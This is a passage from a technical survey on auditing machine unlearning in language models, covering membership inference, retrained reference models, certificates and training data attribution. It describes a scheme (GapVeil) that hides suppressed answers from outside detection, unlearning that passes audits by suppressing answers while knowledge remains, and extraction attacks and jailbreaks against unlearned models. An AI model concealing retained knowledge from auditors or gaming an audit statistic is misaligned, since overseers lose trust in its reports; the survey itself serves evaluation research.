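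In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) looked for such traces in models unlearned on several benchmarks, including WMDP. They replaced some of the words in each text with near neighbours and recorded how the loss changed across the variants. The losses on the original texts overlapped between forgotten, retained and held-out records, so a score based on loss alone would have missed much of the difference. But the loss was unusually flat around forgotten texts, meaning that small changes of wording hardly affected it. Cohen and colleagues call this residual memorization, although it could equally be an effect of the unlearning procedure. A method that makes a model unresponsive to a passage would flatten the loss around it whether or not any knowledge remained.

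Results like these support the argument in *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that a failed membership attack does not imply forgetting. An attack learns to tell training records from unseen ones, and the auditor then applies it to unlearned records, which may resemble neither group. Sun and colleagues derive an upper bound on the audit's error that grows with this mismatch. The error may therefore be large, but the bound does not prove that it is. Their own remedy estimates the fraction of unlearned records that resemble unseen ones, so it still models the unlearned records as a mixture of the same two groups.

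When the weights from before and after unlearning are both public, an attacker can use the two models together to extract deleted text. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that compares a model's output probabilities before and after exact retraining. On benchmarks that included WMDP, this made deleted text easier to extract, in some cases doubling the success rate. The attack can work even if the new model retains none of the deleted data, because the old model still holds it and the difference between the two helps the attacker identify it.

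### Building the evidence in

A provider could also make the deletion trace deliberately strong and offer it as proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose this for people who ask a company to delete their data and want evidence that it did. Their statistic is the average gap, over the tokens of an answer, between the log-probabilities under the original and the unlearned model:

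G = (1/T) · Σ [log p_original(y_t) − log p_unlearned(y_t)]

In this audit, a model is auditable if the score G separates data requested for deletion from retained data, as measured by AUROC. Several unlearning methods did poorly on this measure. Gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.623 on the largest forget set from TOFU.

GapWiden, proposed as a remedy for such methods, is a further round of fine-tuning. It penalises the model whenever G on a forgotten answer is below 6 nats, and penalises any gap on retained answers. Six nats per token is a factor of about 400, so a ten-token answer becomes roughly 10²⁶ times less likely. After GapWiden, the gradient-ascent model scored 1.000.

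A gap that wide changes the model's answers, and outsiders could notice which subjects it avoids. A second component, GapVeil, hides the change when the model is in use:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes G for the draft, using both models.
3. If G is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise the original model drafts again, with the content words of the rejected draft forbidden.
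5. After three more drafts, the system returns the one with the smallest gap, even if none passed.

Averaged over eleven unlearning methods on that forget set, the score for resisting outside detection rose from 0.753 to 0.993, where 1 means an attacker does no better than chance. Performance on retained questions rose from 0.631 to 0.955, which is unsurprising because the original model now writes all the answers. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, retained performance fell because the forget and retain sets overlap and the system rejected good answers.

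A high audit score shows that the provider made certain answers much less likely in one set of weights than in another, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Because GapWiden trains on the audit statistic itself, passing the audit is nearly the same as meeting the training objective. Even without GapWiden, RMU scored 0.999 on the same forget set, and handwritten jailbreaks have worked on other RMU models.

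The full system is an even weaker case, because the service keeps running the original model with all its knowledge. In one published example, the original model is asked whether the works of an invented author, Kalkidan Abera, are used in education, and it names two of her books as course material. The GapVeil answer drops the titles but still states that institutions around the world use her works as textbooks. The scheme is also unsuitable for hazardous knowledge in open models. Tiwary and colleagues intend it for services that keep their weights secret, and warn that in a published model the engineered gap could help someone extract the data it marks.

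### From records to capability

Suppose a forget set consists of 40 papers that describe a hazardous laboratory protocol, while the retained data include 60 reviews and theses that restate its steps in other words. The developer retrains the model from scratch without the 40 papers. A membership inference audit then does no better than chance at distinguishing them from well-matched papers that were also left out of training, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The model can still describe the protocol because it learned the steps from the reviews and theses.

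Knowing the protocol makes the 40 papers only very slightly easier to predict. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token paper carry the critical details, and the model's knowledge lowers the loss on each of them by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.012 nats per token. Good comparison papers are unseen papers on the same subject, so knowing the protocol helps the model predict those too, and a closer match cancels more of the effect from the AUROC. Likewise, when Gulati and Wunder repaired BookMIA, matching the source brought the score back to chance by cancelling whatever the model had learned from related passages. This design is right for auditing deleted records, but it can't detect knowledge that survives through other texts.

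Conversely, unlearning might leave one of the 40 papers detectable because the model still predicts its reference list or an author's odd phrasing unusually well. The auditor would correctly flag the paper, even though nobody could extract any step of the protocol from the model.

Of the 1,000 texts that one attack ranked most likely to be training data, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues, who ran the attack, then measured the probability the model gave to the next 50 tokens of each text, given the first 50. Even for the member text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of extracting the passage. A text's presence in the training data can therefore be detectable even when the text is hard to extract. This does not prove that the model learned nothing from these texts, because a model can learn a fact without being able to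 recite the passage it came from.

Deeb and Roger reject membership inference as a measure of protection against misuse. A membership test estimates how likely it is that a data point was absent from the training corpus, but someone trying to misuse the model needs only the fact, which other documents may also have supplied. Under their definition of information, the weights can be independent of whether a particular paper was in the training data and still depend on the answer the paper contains.

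A positive result shows that deletion failed, even if the model cannot explain the protocol. If the model predicts the deleted papers better than matched papers it never saw, and the retrained reference shows no such difference, then the model's weights still carry some influence from the deleted text. A developer who claimed to have removed that influence is wrong. The result is stronger evidence of capability when a critical detail appears in only one document, because no retained paper could have supplied it. The auditor still has to check that the remaining influence includes the detail and not just the wording around it.

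This reply applies only to positive results, and it requires a test sensitive enough to produce them. For text that appeared once in pretraining, even the attack by Hayes and colleagues could barely distinguish training data from unseen data in some models before any unlearning.

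## Comparison with models retrained without the data

Gulati and Wunder discovered the fault in their BookMIA audit only because they had also trained a model without the forget set. An auditor with such a model can also compare it directly with the unlearned model, on the deleted texts and on any other input.

A model retrained only on the retain set is usually treated as the gold standard because, by construction, the forget set has not influenced it (*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026). The retrained model also shows how much unlearning should change. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) points out that comparing an unlearned model with the original measures only how much it has changed. Judging whether it changed in the right way requires comparing it with the retrained model.

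### A distribution of models

Training runs produce different models because each run starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Hardware rounding adds further small differences. The reference is therefore a distribution of models, and each retrained model is one sample from it.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that compared unlearned models with models retrained without the deleted data. Nearly 1,200 teams wrote algorithms to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that guesses age from faces. The organisers trained 512 models without those photographs and ran each algorithm 512 times. For every deleted photograph, they recorded each model's confidence in the right answer and searched for the cut-offs that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones.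 An algorithm scored well if even the best cut-offs separated the two groups poorly.

The competition also showed why a simple average is not enough. The retrained models classified 85.6 per cent of the deleted photographs correctly, so an unlearned model should do about the same. Several algorithms came similarly close to this figure but scored very differently in the full comparison, because a model can match the retrained models on average and still differ greatly from them on individual photographs. According to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), standard evaluations of language models do not truly compare distributions.

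The model that the developer starts from adds further variation. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 random seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. If a study averages over I starting models with J unlearning runs on each, the variance of its result is

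(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance between starting models and σ²_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Repeating the unlearning reduces only σ²_unlearn's share. For most methods σ²_train was the larger of the two, so a result from one starting model may not hold for the next, however often the researchers repeat the unlearning.

The order of training matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets in four orders. They then tried to remove one of the datasets, which consisted of safety refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when training had begun with them and by 2.9 when it had ended with them. A method that uses only the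 forget set has no information about the order, so it cannot match the retrained model for every training history.

Giving each training order its own reference would not help in the simplified linear model that Yu and colleagues analyse. The predictions of the two unlearned models move apart exponentially as gradient ascent continues, while the two references stay fixed, so at least one model must end up far from its reference. The argument does not cover methods that also train on a retain set, such as RMU.

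### An experiment with invented facts

Language models rarely come with a retrained reference. Yang and Yeung, whose *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* appeared in July 2026, built an experiment in which they could train one every time. They invented facts about made-up subjects and taught them to small open models by continuing the models' pretraining for 200 to 250 steps. Each experiment had four facts to forget and four to retain:

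| Model | Forget facts | Retain facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | never seen | never seen |
| Injected | learned | learned |
| Retrained reference | never seen | learned |
| Candidate | learned, then unlearned | learned |

The retain facts prevent a trivial solution. Without them, a developer could restore the base model and have forgotten everything perfectly.

Yang and Yeung used nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds per model. In each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells, they applied four or five unlearning methods at four settings, for a total of 820 candidates. The methods included gradient ascent and NPO, both with a retain loss.

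They also measured how much retraining varies. In one cell from each family, they built the reference from three independent runs and compared the log-probabilities that the resulting models gave to individual facts. At the 90th percentile, the runs differed by 0.93 nats in the median family. Across families, this difference ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, and 2.92 nats is a factor of about 19 in probability. These figures are rough because each family had only three runs. Still, if two properly retrained models can differ by 0.93 nats on a fact, an auditor can't fault an unlearned model for differing from the reference by 0.5 nats.

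### Trained and held-out phrasings

A common way to judge a candidate is to compare its answers with the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. They then tested the candidates that met this criterion on paraphrases not used in training or unlearning.

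On the paraphrases, the negative log-likelihood of the forgotten answers was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 3.16. A lower negative log-likelihood means a more probable answer, and this gap means the candidates typically gave a forgotten answer about 17 times the probability it would have had if they had never learned it. Although they matched the reference on the familiar phrasings, they had retained the facts. In the noisiest family, retraining alone could produce a gap this large on a single fact, but chance is unlikely to produce it as an average over 948 measurements.

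Methods that train on particular phrasings did worst. Between 77 and 87 per cent of the candidates from gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion failed a test on held-out paraphrases. KL reversion trains the model to answer questions about the facts to be forgotten as the base model would. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change caused by learning the facts, made the model forget the facts across different phrasings but damaged the facts it was meant to keep.

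This result also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Yang and Yeung class KL reversion as a method that restores a model rather than one that suppresses its answers, because its candidates were closer to the reference than those from gradient ascent and NPO, but they measured that closeness on trained phrasings.

Languages can hide the same failure. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned 103 models and trained a matched reference for each. They expressed the access that remained after unlearning as

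R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_fine-tuned − p_reference)

where each p is the average probability of the right answers. R is 0 for a model that matches the reference and 1 for a model that has forgotten nothing. With RMU, R was about 0 in the language used for unlearning, but it averaged 0.37 when the question and answer were both in another language, and 0.75 in the worst language. Even a change of alphabet could be enough. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, one model's probability for an invented author's genre fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the question was in ordinary Hindi script, the probability only fell from 0.984 to 0.955.

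The problem extends to real facts that a model learned in pretraining. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Llama model on 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, counting a fact as known if any version of a question revealed it. After NPO, the model knew 16 per cent of the facts when asked directly and 96 per cent across all forms of question. After RMU, the figures were 4 and 100 per cent. Some of the rise comes from reversed questions, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A model could answer this just by knowing that Challenger was lost. Without the reversed questions, the totals were 28 per cent for NPO and 80 per cent for RMU, so the evidence of hidden knowledge is much stronger for RMU.

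Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found the opposite for paraphrases. They taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about events after its release, then applied six unlearning methods. They scored the models out of 100 on the overlap between each written answer and the right one. Rewording the questions changed scores on forgotten facts by −3.7 to +1.6 points.

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Overlap rises only if the model writes out the answer, and an answer can become 17 times more probable, say from 1 in 100,000 to 17 in 100,000, and still almost never appear. Measuring probabilities can therefore detect smaller remnants of knowledge. The unlearned models in this experiment did not match the retrained model either. The retrained model scored 20.8 on the forgotten facts, while the six methods scored between 1.9 and 14.7 in the language used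 for unlearning, so they suppressed the answers more than retraining would.

### A certificate that the reference failed

Developers usually have no reference, so Yang and Yeung tried to build a certificate that works without one. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

1. It passes a held-out screen, which looks for signs that it still knows the forget facts.
2. Its negative log-likelihood on the retain facts is at most 0.5 nats.
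3. After further training on the forget facts, its behaviour on retained facts and ordinary text is within 0.5 nats of the injected model's. This "round trip" is meant to expose lasting damage from unlearning.

Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed the certificate. Yang and Yeung also tested the retrained reference, which passed in 1 of the 45 cells, so the candidates' low pass rate does not by itself show that unlearning methods are very poor. The reference met the screen in 43 cells, the retain threshold in 11 and the round-trip threshold in 7.

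The fixed thresholds were the problem. The injected model had learned the retain facts and unlearned nothing, yet it met the retain threshold in only 4 cells, because models of this size did not memorise the invented facts well enough. It also failed its own round trip in 31 cells, because extra training makes any model drift, and the drift grew with the number of steps. Since the certificate rejected both the starting model and the ideal result, it can't measure the quality of models in between.

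The held-out screen fared much better. It uses the change in negative log-likelihood from the base model to the candidate, measured on held-out paraphrases:

Δ = NLL_candidate − NLL_base

The auditor computes Δ for each forget fact and for a set of probes, which are similar invented facts that were in no model's training data. Subtracting the base model's value corrects for differences in how easy the facts are to guess, and the probes correct for general damage to the candidate, which raises its loss on everything. If the values for the forget facts are systematically lower than those for the probes, the candidate still has some of the knowledge.

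Yang and Yeung tested the screen on models whose status they knew, using a sealed set of paraphrases that they scored only once. The screen rejected the injected model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. They also tested a version of the injected model with 10 subtracted from the raw scores of the answer tokens, which hides the answers but leaves all the knowledge in the weights. The screen accepted this version in 28 cells because it checks only for answers that are too probable. With added checks for answers that are too improbable and for damage to retained material, the altered model still passed in 12 cells, another case in which a finite set of questions failed to detect hidden knowledge.

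### How many facts a test needs

The screen's first version could not have rejected any candidate, however much knowledge the candidate retained. The screen ranks the Δ values of m forget facts and n probes together and calculates how likely the ranking would be by chance. The strongest evidence of remaining knowledge is all the forget facts ranking below all the probes. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/C(m+n, m), where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n.

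The auditor also has to allow for testing many candidates at once. With K candidates and an accepted error rate of α, the correction that Yang and Yeung used requires the strongest result to have a probability of at most α/K. The test can therefore reject a candidate only if

C(m+n, m) ≥ K/α

With K = 20 candidates and α = 0.05, the test requires a chance probability of at most α/K, or 1 in 400. Four forget facts and four probes can be split into two groups of four in only C(8, 4) = 70 ways, so even a perfect separation has a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. This version therefore excluded none of the 820 candidates, and an auditor unaware of this limitation could have reported that all of them had passed.

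With 16 probes, there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 possible arrangements, and the screen excluded 498 candidates. Eight probes would have met the rule with 495 arrangements, but the test could then reject a candidate only if the separation were perfect. Sixteen leave some room for noise, since the test can still reject a candidate when up to 4 of the 64 pairs of forget fact and probe are in the wrong order. Extra probes also take little work because the auditor only has to run them through the models, while extra forget facts would change what the models learn.

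Meeting the rule makes rejection possible but does not give the test enough power to detect small remnants of knowledge. The 322 candidates that passed the screen had a median absolute gap of 1.93 nats between forget facts and probes. Only 28 per cent were equivalent, within a tolerance of 0.93 nats, to a model that had never learned the facts.

### Certificates that abstain

Yang and Yeung then revised the certificate to compare candidates with the reference. A candidate still had to pass the screen, but its results on the forget facts also had to differ from the reference's by no more than the family's retraining noise. Its damage to retained material could exceed the injected model's only by a similar margin. If no candidate in a cell met all the conditions, the certificate returned "uncertified" rather than selecting the least bad one.

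The new certificate accepted at least one candidate in 15 of the 45 cells and abstained in the other 30. In those 15 cells, the chosen candidates were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out paraphrases of the forget facts, compared with 5.17 nats for the candidates that looked best on trained phrasings. The comparison favours the new certificate because it selects for closeness on held-out paraphrases, but 5.17 nats is still a poor result for the older criterion.

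The number of certified cells is less reliable because it depends on the tolerance. Of the 38 certified candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, which had the loosest tolerance because its retraining noise was 2.92 nats. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 candidates in 4 cells passed. A certificate of this kind should always state its tolerance, since candidates pass more easily when retraining is less predictable.

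### When no threshold can be identified

The recalibrated certificate requires a reference model retrained without the forget set, which developers usually lack. The screen instead uses facts the model never learned to estimate how improbable a forgotten answer should be. This estimate is sound only if a retrained model would assign forgotten answers about the same probability as answers involving facts it never learned.

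That holds for invented facts unrelated to anything else in the training data, but it fails when a model can work out the answer from the retained data. Suppose the retained texts imply a forgotten fact in one case but not in another, and everything an auditor can observe without the retrained model is the same in both. The right threshold is lower in the first case, because the retrained model would still assign the answer a fairly high probability. Any rule based on the observations must choose the same candidate in both cases, so if no candidate is right for both, the rule is wrong in at least one. Yang and Yeung prove that, under strong assumptions about the candidates, an auditor can choose reliably without the retrained model exactly when the observations determine the threshold.

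On TOFU, a model retrained without the forgotten data gives a very different baseline from questions that no model has seen. TOFU's answers share a recognisable style, which a model can learn from the authors that remain in its training data. The official reference, trained without a tenth of the authors, gave the forgotten answers a negative log-likelihood of about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for the new questions. A candidate that matched the reference would therefore appear to remember far too much when judged against the new questions. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, and the right verdict was "uncertified". The test used 40 forget facts and 40 probes, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

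An auditor may be able to detect such cases in advance. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence for a fact in the base model's prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to the answer with the probability the injected model assigned. In a controlled experiment, this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual difference between the reference and the injected model. But the auditor must know which retained texts support the fact, and this is hard to find out for knowledge from pretraining.

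### Hazardous knowledge in large models

Retraining was practical for Yang and Yeung because they repeated only the short stage in which their small models learned the invented facts. Lanyon and colleagues likewise needed about ten minutes to fit a one-billion-parameter Llama model to TOFU. For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, a true reference requires a new pretraining run, and measuring retraining noise requires several. A developer able to do this could release a retrained model and skip unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues argue more generally that an approximate method loses its purpose if checking it takes more computation than retraining.

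One proposal is to test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for new forget sets, which avoids retraining a model for each one. This would require strong evidence that the method works as well on those sets, and the effects of random seeds and training order give reason to doubt that it does. Other researchers try to predict how a retrained model would behave without training it, and a few teams have pretrained large models from scratch on filtered data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) argues that comparison with an unknown, random reference makes unlearning hard to audit. It proposes a criterion that needs only the released model and the original data, though an auditor must still know which data to remove.

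Nobody has a complete list of the training examples that contain hazardous knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* defines the ideal reference as a model trained without any example of the unwanted concept, but acknowledges that developers may be unable to identify all the examples. It also notes that researchers often work on models whose training data they don't control, so the texts in their forget sets may never have been in the data. In that case, retraining without the forget set would just repeat the original training with different randomness. The retrained model would still have all the hazardous knowledge, so an unlearning method could match it by doing nothing.

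Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because what the developer chooses to keep limits what the model should lose. They could draw this boundary by hand for the Challenger disaster, with 25 facts to forget and questions about other shuttles and missions to keep. Hazardous biology has no such natural boundary. A developer would have to decide whether the forget set should include papers on vaccine design, laboratory safety or the natural evolution of viruses, many of which contain both useful and dangerous details. Developers who drew the boundary differently would train different reference models, and the same unlearned model could match one but not another.

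## Training data attribution over many training runs

An auditor who cannot afford to retrain a large model might still be able to use training data attribution to predict how the retrained model would behave. This method starts from a model trained on all the data and estimates how a measurement of the model, such as its loss on a set of questions, would differ if the developer had left out certain records.

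### Influence functions

Influence functions, the best-known method, come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trace their revival in deep learning to 2017. The calculation makes a record count very slightly less in the training loss, works out how the best-fitting weights would respond, and extends that response in a straight line until the record counts for nothing. For a measurement m, a record z and N training records,

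m(without z) − m(with z) ≈ (1/N) · ∇m(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on z, which points in the direction that makes the weights fit z worse. Removing z lets the weights shift that way. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the shift smaller in directions where the other data constrain the weights tightly and larger where they do not. The gradient of m converts the shift into a change in the measurement, and 1/N is the record's share of the average loss. If m is the loss on hazardous questions, a positive result means that z helped the model answer them.

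Suppose a model with a single weight estimates the average of ten numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. H is 1 and the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the estimate by −9/10, or −0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the actual shift is −1.

A language model's H is far too large to compute, since 7 billion weights would give it 49 quintillion entries. Researchers instead use approximations such as EK-FAC, which approximates H layer by layer with much smaller matrices. The usual derivation also assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss. This is rarely true of neural networks, and when it is false, H may have no usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the standard fix, which is to replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant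 to its diagonal.

### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation follows the updates the model received during training and calculates how the final weights would have changed if training example z had counted slightly less each time it appeared. It does not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. At each training step, it carries forward the sensitivity accumulated so far, adjusts it for the curvature of the loss, and adds a new contribution if the batch contains z.

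Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on reduced data and measured how well each method had predicted the order of the results, where 1 is a perfect rank correlation:

| Method | What it draws on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.983 |
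| SOURCE | a few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The accurate methods, MAGIC and SOURCE, are the hardest to apply to a published model because they need checkpoints saved during training, and most developers release only the final weights. An outside auditor could therefore use these methods only on fine-tuning that the auditor had run.

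*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to trust the formula that needs less computation. They prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches, except in directions where the loss is flat. When they trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90 per cent late in training.

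### From one model to a distribution

Both methods describe what would have happened to a particular training run, whereas the retrained reference is a whole distribution of models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict how that distribution depends on the dataset. They define the distributional influence of a record as

DistInf(z) = Δ(distribution of m with z, distribution of m without z)

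where Δ is any measure of how two distributions differ. It could be the difference between their means or between their variances. It could also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other.

The choice of measure matters because removing a record can change the spread of results while barely changing the average. For example, predictions of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have the same mean as predictions of 1, 2 and 3. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this effect in a simple regression. They trained many models on the same points and recorded each model's prediction at one test input. Removing the 30th point shifted the mean most. Removing the 31st shifted it only modestly but made the models disagree much more, and the 31st was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance.

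They also ranked 20 subsets of data by the effect of removing each one. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the two subsets that most affected the mean and the two that most affected the variance overlapped by 11 per cent, on average over the test inputs. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 per cent.

### A possible audit

An auditor could apply the same idea to hazardous knowledge in five steps:

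1. Choose a hazard score, such as the average log-probability of the right answers to a set of proxy questions.
2. Obtain several models trained on the full data with different random seeds.
3. For each model, use attribution to predict how the score would change without the hazardous corpus, and add the change to the model's score.
4. Treat the results as a sample of the scores that retrained models would get.
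5. Score the unlearned model and check whether that score would be unusual in the sample.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the middle three steps to predict retrained models, and the other steps extend their method to unlearning. The score need not be a probability. Software released by Quirke and colleagues can also attribute the grades that a second language model gives to written answers.

In an invented example, ten models trained on everything score about −2.0 nats. Their predicted scores without the corpus range from −3.5 to −2.5, with a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. An unlearned model that scores −3.1 is consistent with these predictions, but one that scores −6.0 falls far below their range.

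An unlearned model's score of −2.2 is higher than all ten predictions, which suggests that the model kept some of the knowledge. But a score from the same distribution as the predictions would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being the highest of the eleven. An auditor who relies on ranks and accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate needs at least 19 predictions to fail a model for scoring too high. Assuming a normal distribution would lower the estimated chance of a score this high to between 1 and 2 per cent, but that assumption is hard to check with ten values.

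The verdict also depends on predicting the spread correctly. If removing the corpus made training less consistent and raised the standard deviation to 0.8, a score of −2.2 would be only one standard deviation above the mean, and the auditor would have no grounds to reject it.

The second step is a serious obstacle for knowledge learned in pretraining. Nineteen pretraining runs on the full data cost about as much as nineteen runs without the hazardous corpus, and the runs without it would give the auditor the real distribution instead of a predicted one. Prediction saves money only if the developer reuses the same runs for many forget sets, or if the hazardous data entered in a short, cheap stage of training.

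### Unlearning by predicted retraining

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) uses predictions of this kind to do the unlearning itself. Gradient ascent, by contrast, raises the loss on deleted examples with no information about how high it would be in a model retrained without them. The right level differs between examples, so whenever gradient ascent stops, the loss is too high on some examples and too low on others.

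Their solution begins with a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts a model's output on an input x from the list of training examples. They train many models on random subsets of the data and use regression to give every training example i a coefficient β_i(x), its estimated contribution to the output. The prediction for a model retrained without the forget set F is then

h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in F

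where f(x) is the original model's output. In datamodel matching, they fine-tune the original model until its outputs agree with h on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set.

To judge the result, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the right class. For each image, they compared the margins of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, and a score of zero means the two distributions match. Unlike a membership audit, this test detects a model that unlearning has reduced to random guessing, because the retrained models do not guess at random. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) applies the same metric to gradient ascent and shows why the choice of test inputs matters. Even before any unlearning, the original model resembles the retrained models on ordinary validation images and differs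 sharply only on the forget set.

Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and did better than earlier methods. When Georgiev and colleagues used a retrained model's true outputs instead of predicted ones, fine-tuning took less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. That figure excludes the computation for the datamodels, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A method based on influence functions reduced this computation by a factor of 1,000 and still beat the earlier methods, though it matched full retraining less closely than datamodel matching did.

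All these experiments used image classifiers with few classes. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method directly to language modelling would take a great deal of computation.

### Attribution of hazardous knowledge

Quirke and colleagues applied attribution to a hazardous topic in a language model. They took one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent of them from WMDP's forget set. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the screened WMDP-Bio questions.

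As a check, they retrained the model without the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC had ranked highest. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent, so MAGIC had clearly found tokens that mattered more than most. But if the loss is in nats, a rise of 0.062 lowers the probability of a typical right answer by only about 6 per cent, so removing those tokens was far from removing the capability. The experiment also covers only knowledge the model gained in fine-tuning, and it compares single retrained models without estimating how much the results vary between runs.

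An auditor could use such rankings to find hazardous texts that a forget set missed. Certifying that a language model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder, and no published study appears to have used attribution, distributional or otherwise, to do it.

Two other papers use attribution scores to judge or guide unlearning, but their scores measure something weaker. In *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) put passages from a dataset into the prompt and measure how much the model's answers change. If the answers barely change, they infer that the model already relied on that dataset. One of their two scores was between 0.59 and 0.63 for a well-known set of questions that the four models had probably seen in training, and between 0.38 and 0.46 for an altered version that none of them had seen. A fairly high score can therefore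 come from resemblance to training data alone. A low score after unlearning is no better as evidence of removal, because a model that suppresses an answer until the prompt supplies it would behave like one that never learned it.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model until a classifier no longer links its answers to the owner of the deleted data. They say they cannot directly show that reaching this objective implies perfect unlearning, and offer a correlation instead. Because the training optimises the score of a classifier that reads only the answers, a model could pass by changing how it answers while its weights still hold the facts.

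### How far to trust the prediction

Influence functions extrapolate linearly from a tiny change in the training data, so their predictions can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a hazardous corpus. In the model that estimates an average, suppose the auditor removes five of the ten numbers, and these five average 8. The formula adds up five separate predictions and gives a shift of −1.5. The remaining numbers average 2, so the estimate actually falls from 5 to 2, which is twice the predicted shift.

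Similar texts make the error worse. If two papers describe the same protocol, removing either one changes little because the other remains, but removing both may eliminate the knowledge, an effect missed by adding up the two small changes. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the additive estimate tends to understate the effect of removing a group of similar examples, and adds a term for each pair of examples to correct it. The corrected estimate followed actual retraining more closely in six tests, the largest of which used a small image classifier. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also finds that redundancy in the training text makes attribution less accurate for language models.

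Underestimating how much a model's scores would fall if it were trained without the corpus would favour the developer in an audit. The predicted scores would be too high, so an unlearned model that kept some of the knowledge could plausibly pass for such a model.

Tests on language models have so far removed little data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its method on four test passages by retraining without 20, 50 or 100 examples, at most 0.6 per cent of the training set. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleted 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data from four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, choosing the examples that influence functions linked most strongly to declining unanswerable questions. The effects were unstable and were sometimes the opposite of those predicted. This may be partly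 because the influence functions predicted the probability of fixed answers, while the researchers measured how often the model declined. An audit that predicts one hazard score when another matters would have the same weakness.

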